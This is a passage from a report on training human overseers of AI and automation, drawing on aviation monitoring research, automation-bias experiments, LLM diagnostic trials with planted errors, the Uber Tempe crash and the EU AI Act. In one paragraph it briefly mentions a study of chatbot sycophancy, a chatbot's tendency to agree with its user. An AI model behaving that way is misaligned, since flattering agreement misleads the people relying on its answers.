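The table gives the usual requirements for pilots of large passenger aircraft.

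| Requirement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Flying experience before a first job as a first officer | Usually 1,500 hours | About 200 hours can be enough |
| Course on the particular type of aircraft | Yes | Yes |
| Simulator check or training | Captains every 6 months, first officers every 12 | A check for everyone every 6 months |
| Check during a normal flight | Captains, every 12 months | Everyone, every 12 months |
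| Recent practice | 3 take-offs and landings in the past 90 days | 3 take-offs and landings in the past 90 days |

American rules set a lower threshold for former military pilots and some graduates. American and European authorities both let airlines use approved alternative programmes with different intervals. European airlines must also train pilots on all the major system failures of an aircraft every three years.

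A pilot qualified on an Airbus A320 needs a course and a test on the Boeing 737 before she can fly one. A general certificate in AI oversight would be more like a licence to fly any aircraft, since it would not require training on each AI system.

Pilots also report small mistakes through a confidential system that NASA has run for American aviation since 1976, so instructors can learn about errors that harmed nobody. Most people who oversee AI have no similar reporting system.

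If the recruitment agency gave each of its 40 recruiters one day of practice and testing every six months, it would use 80 working days a year, compared with the ten it used for its two-hour course.

### What experienced pilots miss

In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were so busy with a burned-out indicator light that they didn't notice their aircraft slowly descending into the Florida Everglades. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, describe how airlines responded by making one pilot responsible for flying and the other for monitoring. The monitoring pilot's duties include making a callout when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude.

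Casner (a NASA psychologist) and Schooler tested how reliably pilots make callouts while monitoring a flight. They put 16 active Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator and asked them to monitor three stretches of flight of about 16 minutes each. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%. Only one pilot made every callout.

Interruptions explained part of this. Pilots who were only monitoring when a callout was due made 82% of their callouts, compared with 42% for pilots who were talking or operating equipment at that moment. These activities were mostly part of the job, such as answering air traffic control.

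Daydreaming was the other main problem. About every two minutes, the experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and 36% of the time it had nothing to do with the flight. When the automation did most of the flying, pilots in both roles mainly watched it, but they reported unrelated thoughts 41% of the time as the monitoring pilot and only 21% as the pilot flying, so the role itself seemed to matter. Someone appointed to "oversee" an AI system might similarly feel less involved in the work than if the decision were hers.

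The pilots did have some control over their daydreaming. On approach to the airport, where there were breaks between altitude changes, 84% of their unrelated thoughts fell in those breaks and did little harm. During the earlier descent, the altitude changes came without breaks. Pilots who reported unrelated thoughts soon after a callout was due had made 68% of those callouts, compared with 91% for pilots who were thinking about the flight. Experienced people may therefore be good at choosing when to relax, if the work gives them safe moments to do it.

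*Mission Impossible?*, UC Santa Barbara's account of the study, concludes that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers, however carefully they are selected or trained. The experiment doesn't show this, because it didn't compare different amounts of training. Casner and Schooler themselves suggest teaching pilots that they are worse at multitasking than they think, and teaching them to manage daydreaming as they already manage fatigue.

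Much more would also have to go wrong for a missed callout to lead to an accident. The other pilot in the simulator worked with the researchers and had instructions not to volunteer help, whereas a real colleague might have spoken up. But the participants knew that an experimenter was sitting behind them, and most people concentrate better when watched.

Reliable automation makes daydreaming more tempting. In Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in flight* (2014), 18 pilots flew an arrival into New York in the same simulator. They reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time when the flight was going to plan and 7% when they were about to miss a required altitude or speed. The automation also had a benefit. When pilots used more of it, 56% of their thoughts were about the wider flight, such as planning ahead, compared with 29% when they used less. But they chose the level of automation themselves,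 so they may have used more of it when they already had time to think.

Pilots also overlook what the automation is doing. Researchers tracked the eyes of 20 experienced 747 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight that included several difficult automation events. The pilots checked speed, altitude and other basic information far more than the indicators showing the autopilot's current mode, such as descending or holding an altitude. They often failed to confirm a mode they had selected or to notice when the autopilot changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the indicator but didn't work out what the mode meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed these lapses partly to displays that made the automation hard to follow and partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge. Training can fill those knowledge gaps, but it can't make a small indicator easier to notice.

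A working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry reached a similar conclusion in 2013. It reviewed 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 reports from pilots and others, and observations from more than 9,000 ordinary flights. It found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and hesitated to intervene, and it recommended changes to cockpit design and procedures as well as to training. It also found that pilots often deal with problems before they become dangerous, successes that accident statistics leave out.

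### Does a second pilot help?

Pilots in the same cockpit don't miss callouts independently. They hear the same interruptions, see the same displays and may each assume that somebody else is watching. If their misses were independent and each pilot missed a quarter of callouts, two pilots would both miss the same one only about 6% of the time, and four pilots would all miss it 0.4% of the time. In 2013, an airliner with four pilots in the cockpit crashed in San Francisco after slowing to an unsafe speed. Casner and Schooler point out that none of the four noticed the falling airspeed, even though an instrument directly in front of them showed it.

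Experiments also suggest that working as a crew doesn't reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that students working in pairs on a simulated flying task were just as likely as students working alone to follow wrong automated advice and to miss problems that the automation hadn't reported. Training about automation bias made students less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss unreported problems.

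Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then repeated the test with professional pilots. Crews still showed automation bias, and neither training about the bias nor on-screen prompts to verify information had a detectable effect. This is the closest test so far of the AI Act's idea that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, and the result is discouraging. But professional pilots are hard to recruit, so the experiment was small and could have missed a moderate benefit.

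The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) states more firmly that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is right if it means that training can't eliminate the bias, but some training does reduce it. The students who learned about the bias followed wrong advice less often, and a different kind of training has worked better.

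What crew members say to each other may matter more than how many people are present. *Thoughts in flight* mentions an earlier experiment by Casner in which pilots using a navigation system kept better track of where they were if they exchanged a few routine words about their position and destination. Two radiologists who approve the same result without discussing it wouldn't get this benefit.

### Meeting failures instead of hearing about them

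The best evidence for training against automation bias comes from engineering students in Berlin rather than pilots. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), 23 students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and suggested a diagnosis. The students could check the diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but they had to click to display each one.

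The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the other half, it missed two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter made sure the students noticed. In the subsequent test, the aid missed two faults and later misdiagnosed another.

| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned and met missed faults in training |
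|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Two missed alarms in training had a large effect, but the students who had only heard the warning caught up as soon as the aid had failed once. The training let students experience that first failure in the classroom instead of on the job. This is very valuable where a first failure could kill someone, and matters less where the failure is easy to correct.

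The training did not help students with wrong diagnoses. Those who had learned not to rely on the alarm still trusted the aid's diagnosis, as if it came from a separate device. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Manzey, Bahner and Hüper instead exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses. These trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't check more often for faults while the alarm was silent. Some participants in that experiment still followed wrong advice.

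A larger experiment, with 88 engineering students, suggests that seeing an aid give a wrong diagnosis does make people less likely to follow the next one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010, *Misuse of automation*) again warned everyone to cross-check. For half of the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't seen it fail. The benefit was still there after up to two hours of work.

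Only 11 people made the error, so the result could have changed if three or four people had decided differently. The session also took place on a single day, whereas pilots have to remember their simulator training for months. Still, students were better prepared for the kind of failure they had already met, which fits the earlier findings.

Five of those 11 students had opened all the readings they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Four of them seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. A hospital that logs whether its radiologists open the original scan would count people like them as careful overseers.

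### Why might a real failure teach more than a warning?

Everyone in these experiments had been warned that the aid could fail, so the warning can't explain the difference. One likely reason for the difference is that people could learn almost nothing from the warning about how often the aid would fail. A student who has just watched it fail will expect another failure soon, while one who has seen it work 20 times in a row has good reason to think failures are very rare.

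Trust also falls faster than it grows. Reichenbach and colleagues asked students to rate the aid's trustworthiness every half hour. Ratings dropped sharply after one failure, then rose slowly over the next two half-hour blocks of correct diagnoses, but never reached those of the group that hadn't seen a failure. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also conclude that failures affect people more strongly than good experience does, but the same researchers ran the experiments, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

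A third possibility is that trainees learn what a failure looks like. An aid that misses a fault gives no sign of it. People can learn this from a text, but being caught out also teaches them which readings would have revealed the fault.

For a hospital, this suggests practice sessions in which the software misses some bleeds and reports others that aren't there. The sessions should include both errors, because practice with missed bleeds may not make radiologists more sceptical of false alarms. They would also need to keep the errors rare or explain how rare they really are. If the software is wrong on one scan in five during training and one in a thousand at work, radiologists may reject advice that would have helped their patients.

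### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots can't practise for a failure they haven't been told about. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In response, software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots corrected it.

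Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. Pilots who already flew the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course, without a simulator session. Boeing assumed that if MCAS went wrong, crews would recognise it as a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser (the movable tail surface that raises or lowers the nose), and react within seconds.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add to their manuals a description of the fault and the procedure for handling it. The crew of the second aircraft had these written instructions but had never rehearsed the situation they faced. They cut the power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

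The FAA's own risk analysis from December 2018 shows how little even excellent responses would have helped. It assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle the fault correctly, yet predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if the software stayed the same. On a simple reading, that implies about 1,500 faults:

1,500 faults × 0.01 crews who fail = 15 crashes.

Training that halved the share of failing crews would bring this down to seven or eight, and so would a design change that halved the number of faults. But it is very hard to raise correct responses from 99% to 99.9%, whereas a second sensor can prevent most of the faults from reaching the pilots.

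When the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, it required both pilot training and changes to MCAS, the software that can automatically push the plane's nose down. MCAS now compares two sensors and doesn't act if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the sensors indicate that the nose is too high, and never so strongly that the pilots can't override it with the control column. Pilots must complete a simulator session that covers MCAS. The software changes protect passengers even if the crew have forgotten their training, and the training helps with faults that the software doesn't handle.

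The case also shows that an employer's training depends on what the manufacturer discloses. A hospital, for example, can't train its radiologists to watch for a function that the provider left out of the manual.

### Are pilots really an upper limit?

Intensive training seems to have made flying safer, but nobody knows by how much, because no experiment has compared trained airline pilots with untrained ones. Fatal accidents on large passenger jets now occur only about once in several million flights, but training isn't the only reason. Engines have become much more reliable, and aircraft now warn their crews about terrain and other aircraft. Confidential reporting has also helped engineers and airlines remove hazards that pilots would otherwise have had to catch.

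European airlines can hire first officers with far fewer flight hours than US airlines can, and they are also very safe. This suggests that hours matter less than the US 1,500-hour rule implies. We can learn little from this comparison about the value of type-specific courses and simulator checks, because both systems require them.

Pilots also tend to have more time than drivers, although shortly after take-off they may have to act almost as fast. The drivers on Volvo's test track had about three seconds after the obstacle reappeared. When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 switched itself off over the Atlantic in 2009, the crew had more than four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, and they still didn't recognise that it had stalled. Most people who oversee AI have even more time, so the evidence from pilots may understate what training could achieve for them.

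Pilots aren't trained primarily in monitoring either. Simulator sessions traditionally concentrate on flying skills and obvious emergencies, such as an engine failure. *Thoughts in flight* says that pilots get little guidance on how to monitor automation actively. The FAA has since made monitoring duties an explicit requirement for airline pilots. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, found very little research on the monitoring pilot, although that role is half of the apparent problem. A course devoted to monitoring might therefore achieve more than pilots' ordinary training does.

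Airlines are now interested in using eye-tracking to teach and assess monitoring. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* reports that a computer model could identify from gaze alone, with 97% accuracy, which member of a two-person crew was flying and which was monitoring. This would help cockpit systems identify each pilot's role, but it doesn't measure whether the monitoring pilot understands what she is looking at.

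Training probably can't eliminate every lapse in attention. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible for humans. But an employer doesn't need perfect vigilance if a second safeguard catches what the overseer misses. Pilots' training is better understood as the most effort a legal duty could realistically demand than as a limit on how well people can perform. A clerk who checks one simple tool, with plenty of time and the evidence in front of her, might catch a larger share of its errors than a 747 captain catches of his callouts, even with much less training.

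## Are trained professionals better overseers of AI?

The best argument against applying research on drivers to professionals is that an employer has far more control over its overseers than a carmaker has over its customers. A hospital can hire people who already know how to read a scan. It can train them for weeks, give them time to check the software's answers and authority to overrule it, and have a supervisor review their work. If these advantages matter enough, an employer can learn very little from research on drivers.

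The evidence partly supports this argument. Experienced professionals resist wrong advice better than beginners, and doctors trained to use AI seem to benefit a lot from it when it is right. But trained doctors who had time and a free choice still did much worse when some of the advice was wrong. Employers also don't always use the control they have.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

The most direct test is a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They reported it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and later published it in NEJM AI. All 44 participants were qualified doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what large language models (programs such as ChatGPT that generate text) can do, how to phrase requests to them, and how to evaluate their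 answers critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's advice. Half the doctors could see ChatGPT's own recommendations, which contained no errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The graders didn't know which group each doctor was in.

| Average result | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
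|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the errors didn't lower scores in the other three, the doctors' reasoning scores were about 28 points lower in the flawed cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the averages also include doctors who may never have seen the wrong advice.

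Everyone in both groups had taken the training, so the trial shows that automation bias persisted after it, but not whether the training reduced that bias. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30, in which case the training cut the loss by more than half. To find out, researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each receiving either sound or flawed advice. They would also need about 176 doctors, four times as many as in this trial, to estimate the effect of training on the loss as precisely as this trial estimated the loss.

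The 14-point gap also doesn't measure how far the wrong advice misled the doctors, because the other group was helped by right advice. Suppose a doctor would score 70% alone, 90% with right advice and 65% with wrong advice. The gap between right and wrong advice is 25 points, but the wrong advice lowered her score by only 5 points from what she would get alone.

Other experiments did include a comparison without AI, and people performed worse with wrong AI advice than on their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their chances of a right decision, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in school tutoring, people also made more mistakes with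 a wrong AI suggestion than with no suggestion.

The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and could choose whether to use ChatGPT or accept its answer. Employers can offer both of these advantages. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the researchers also intended the errors to be ones that trained doctors could identify. Yet time, authority and a fairly long course were not enough to protect the doctors' scores.

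The patients were fictitious, though, so a wrong diagnosis harmed nobody, and doctors in a real clinic would soon stop using advice that is wrong in half of all cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. They compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't, and could barely tell them apart. This is some evidence that doctors don't simply adopt what a chatbot writes. But the researchers didn't plant any errors, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

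### Showing doctors when to be suspicious

The same group then tested a change to the display. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Some of the doctors, chosen at random, saw two cues beside the advice:

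- a general one, which gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test;
- one for the particular case, with a numerical accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light, which the researchers obtained by averaging the ratings of three other language models.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be barely noticeable or about as large as the loss in the earlier trial. Doctors needed at least 10 hours of training to take part, according to the trial's entry on DecenTrialz, a website that lists clinical trials. The cues improved on what training had achieved, but the trial didn't test them on untrained doctors.

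A doctor who learns in a course that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong still has to work out when. A red light shows her which answer to check, at the moment she needs to know. A similar cue could have helped any drivers who missed the potholes in Merriman and colleagues' experiment.

The result may not carry over to ChatGPT's own mistakes, because the researchers wrote the errors in this trial. Three other models could probably recognise many of those errors. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may make some of the same mistakes, and the light would then be green beside a wrong answer. A doctor who had learned to rely on the light might check that answer less carefully than if there were no light. Researchers could measure this risk by repeating the trial with errors that ChatGPT made itself.

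The 7.6-point gain is also an average over sound and flawed advice. Some of it could come from doctors following sound advice more readily when the light was green, which would help patients but would not involve catching errors.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this kind of difference in an experiment with several versions of a display. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. The table compares two of the versions, and its last row averages the other two rows, weighted by how often the AI was right and wrong.

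| | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Responded correctly overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

With the second version, people responded correctly more often overall because they followed the AI more and it was usually right. They caught no more of its errors, and possibly fewer. The study found no sign that richer displays helped people tell good advice from bad. An employer testing a new display should therefore count caught errors separately, especially if the law relies on its staff to catch them.

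The type of information on the display seems to matter more than the amount. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations can stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. A paragraph of fluent reasoning may do neither, but if the display links to the line in the patient's record that contradicts the diagnosis, a doctor could check that line in a few seconds.

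### Do people with AI training do better than people without it?

Few studies directly compare trained and untrained AI users. The result most favourable to training comes from comparing two separate trials of doctors.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested American doctors without first training them to use the language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. On its own, the model scored 16 points higher than the doctors without AI.

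*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan completed by 58 doctors, all of whom had training in AI. Doctors with access to a language model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. They took no longer over each case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

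One way to compare the trials is by the share of the model's advantage that doctors gained by using it. The untrained doctors gained 2 of a possible 16 points, or about an eighth. The trained doctors gained 27.5 of a possible 39, or about 70%. If training caused that difference, it was very valuable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also suggests that doctors with AI-literacy training may benefit more from language models.

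But the trials took place in different countries and at different times. The doctors in Pakistan scored much lower without AI, so they had more to gain, and they may have been more willing to take advice because they found the cases hard. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to training would settle the matter and would be fairly easy to run.

Even a large benefit of this kind wouldn't show that training improves oversight, because a doctor can score well by recognising that ChatGPT usually knows the answer and copying it. Copying would hurt her when the answer is wrong. AI training may help people both use good advice and spot bad advice, or it may mainly make them use AI more.

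Experiments on AI literacy for the general public often measure it by self-report. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) randomly assigned people either to a role-playing exercise that takes them through the training of a language model or to a comparison activity. The 141 people who did the exercise rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 others, a moderate difference of just over half a standard deviation. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both activities discussed AI's limitations. Higher self-ratings don't show that people catch more errors, since people can overestimate their own knowledge, as the new-car buyers did.

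Koyuturk et al. (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied a more specific danger, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. All participants watched a general video about AI literacy and this tendency. The experimental group then learned to monitor when the AI was agreeing with them, and learned five ways to prompt it to be more critical. Because everyone watched the video, this design can show whether specific advice improves on a general introduction, but not whether the introduction itself helps.

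Knowing about AI may not help people who don't know the subject well enough to judge the AI's answers. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then used a chatbot to help diagnose a case. They did not reliably distinguish between the AI's helpful and harmful influences. A student who has been told that chatbots invent things still cannot recognise an invented symptom if she has never studied the disease.

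### Does experience protect people?

Experience in the job gives overseers their own answer to compare with the AI's, and it seems to help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. A supposed AI system suggested a category for how suspicious each mammogram looked. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

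| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to reach the right answer despite a wrong suggestion. A hospital can get this advantage by choosing whom to assign, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The moderately experienced group did only slightly better than the inexperienced one, so a few years in the job may not be enough.

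The advantage is easy to overlook because all three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right. If these rates applied in a hospital where the software was wrong on 2% of mammograms, overall accuracy would be 78.5% for the inexperienced radiologists and 81.6% for the very experienced ones. A manager who looked only at those numbers might decide that juniors could do the work almost as well and, to save money, replace the people most likely to catch an error.

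The system in this experiment was simulated, and its suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the exact percentages don't apply to real software. The order of the groups is more credible because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, other studies also find that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

Expertise helped less in the tutoring study. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, experienced tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. When the AI gave a written explanation but no highlighting, the two groups did not differ significantly. Perhaps laypeople can use a plausible explanation to make up for some of the knowledge they lack, while experts who read it discount some of what they know.

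Experts can also reject good advice. A 2026 article in the trade magazine Medical Economics reports that people often override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and that highly trained experts, including doctors, do so the most. This may explain why the language model did better alone than with a doctor in both diagnostic trials. An expert who rejected all advice would catch every error, so it also matters how experts handle good advice. The very experienced radiologists were at least as accurate as their colleagues when the suggestion was right, so their scepticism apparently did not hurt their accuracy in those cases.

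The article also warns that doctors may lose skills as they rely more on AI. Today's experienced radiologists learned to read mammograms without it. If their successors always see the software's suggestion first, ten years of experience may protect them less than it protects radiologists now. A hospital could guard against this by having junior staff read some scans before seeing the software's answer.

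### A professional overseer in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself on a mapped route. Uber was paying the woman in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a selection and training process that no motorist goes through. Uber considered only applicants with a fairly clean driving record. It then trained them for at least three weeks, partly in a classroom and partly on a closed track, where motorised dummies moved into the road like jaywalking pedestrians. Trainees learned the system's limitations and how to sit with their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They had to pass a written test and a driving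 test, and then spent a week on the road with a mentor.

The operator had since completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. She had never received a reprimand, and at the end of 2017 Uber rewarded her for her overall performance, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. None of these criteria directly measured whether she watched the road.

Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time. It ruled out lack of knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash.

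The operator's phone use broke Uber's rules and was punishable by dismissal, so her case may not show how trained people perform when they try to do their job. But she was not the only operator who broke those rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using phones, then dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB also describes long visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system too little because it rarely fails. On this view, the job itself made misconduct more likely, and an employer should have expected it.

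An employer's ability to supervise its overseers helps only if the employer uses it. Uber could have detected the problem because every test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

Uber had also made the driver's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then had the driver do both jobs, using a tablet, which allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB thinks that a second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. That is plausible, since a colleague in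 the next seat would at least have noticed her watching a television show. But extra people don't always help. The airliner that crashed in San Francisco had several pilots in the cockpit.

The operator was also the last safeguard. Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, to avoid interference between their radars. When Uber's system detected an emergency, it relied on the operator to act instead of braking hard. In Volvo's simulations, the car's standard automatic braking would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

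When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it gave operators at least 30 hours of new instruction, including material on distraction. It also changed the job by putting two people in each car and adding a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to her supervisor. Uber cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four per shift and required a break after two. The NTSB says the second operator and the new monitoring begin to address the failures in oversight. Nobody can tell from this case how much each change helped, because Uber introduced them together and also limited its tests to 25 mph.

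### When does an employee resemble a pilot?

The Tempe operator was an employee, but her working conditions were closer to a motorist's than to a pilot's. She sat alone and had little to do, and nobody told her when she was doing the job badly. A radiologist or a recruiter could work under either kind of conditions, depending on how the employer arranges the work.

| Condition | More like a pilot | More like a motorist |
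|---|---|---|
| Time per case | She can reach her own answer before she accepts the AI's | She has less time than a judgement of her own would take |
| Feedback on errors | She practises on known errors and hears about those she misses | She hears about an error only if it causes visible harm |
| Authority | She can overrule the AI without asking anyone or falling behind | She needs approval, or each override counts against her targets |
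| Workload | She has limited shifts, breaks and few competing tasks | She monitors for hours, or does other work at the same time |

Time per case is the easiest condition to check. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, university experts had 20 minutes to review an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. The doctors in Pakistan had about 50 times as long per case. Many of the university experts tried to review every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

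An employer can work out in advance how much checking is possible. Suppose a recruiter needs four minutes to judge a CV herself, and the agency expects her to approve 300 of the software's rankings in a six-hour day. She has time to judge only 90 of the CVs properly, or 30%. She will approve most of the rankings without a real check unless the software's errors are obvious at a glance or something directs her to the doubtful cases. More training would hardly change this, because she would still not have enough time to apply what she had learned.

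Overseers need time and authority, but these are clearly not sufficient. The doctors in Pakistan had both, and the Tempe operator could have braked at any time. Authority also has to be usable. If a recruiter has to write a paragraph each time she overrules the software but can agree with one click, she will learn to agree. Once Article 26(2) of the AI Act applies, a regulator could reasonably ask to see how long an override takes.

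Feedback is probably the condition that most employers neglect. Airlines create it by simulating failures, and experiments by Bahner and colleagues suggest that people who have met a failure are better prepared for the next one of the same kind. Some jobs provide feedback naturally. A hospital can compare a radiologist's reading with later scans or surgery and tell her what she missed. A recruiter has no such check, because an applicant whom the software wrongly ranked last is never hired and so can't show that the ranking was wrong. She is like the driver whose blind-spot light stays off, and could approve the software's mistakes for years while growing more confident in it. Her agency would have to create the feedback itself, for instance by having a colleague judge a random sample of rejected CVs without seeing the ranking and then discuss any disagreements with her.

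## Where does training rank among safety measures?

Specialists in workplace safety usually prefer that employers remove a danger rather than teach people to avoid it, and they rank training near the bottom of their list of measures. The AI Act sets out a similar order for high-risk systems. Research on accidents at work broadly supports the ranking, though it doesn't show that training is useless.

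### The hierarchy of controls

Specialists call this ranking the hierarchy of controls. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, published by the US government's research institute for workplace safety, lists five levels, starting with the one that generally works best:

1. **Elimination** removes the hazard, as when a factory stops using a toxic chemical.
2. **Substitution** replaces it with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink instead of solvent-based ink.
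3. **Engineering controls** keep the hazard away from people, for example with a barrier or ventilation.
4. **Administrative controls** change how people work. Training belongs here, along with rest breaks, job rotation and slower production lines.
5. **Personal protective equipment**, such as gloves, hard hats and respirators, shields the person who wears it.

The top three levels rank higher because they work "without significant human interaction". A guard over a saw blade protects a tired worker as well as an alert one, but training protects a worker only if he follows it every time. A worker who reaches past the blade 5,000 times a year and follows the procedure 99.9% of the time still puts his hand at risk five times a year.

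Human oversight has the same weakness, because it works only when someone notices an error and acts. It would probably count as an administrative control too. A hospital that trains its radiologists to oversee AI is therefore improving a safeguard that ranks low.

NIOSH says that elimination and substitution are the hardest measures to add to an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. An employer that buys finished AI software is mostly limited to the lower levels, so it has the most influence when it chooses the product.

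### The order in the AI Act

Under Article 9(5), the provider of a high-risk system must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must add mitigation and control measures for the risks it can't eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act lists these measures in the same order after the 2026 amendments.

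The same paragraph requires the provider to consider what knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have. A cautious provider would assume they have very little and make the software safer, but a less cautious one could assume a well-trained radiologist and leave more errors for her to catch.

Article 9(3) limits the provider's task to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If a hospital gives its radiologists too many scans to read, the resulting risk seems to be mainly the hospital's responsibility.

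The Act also eliminates some hazards. For example, Article 5 bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

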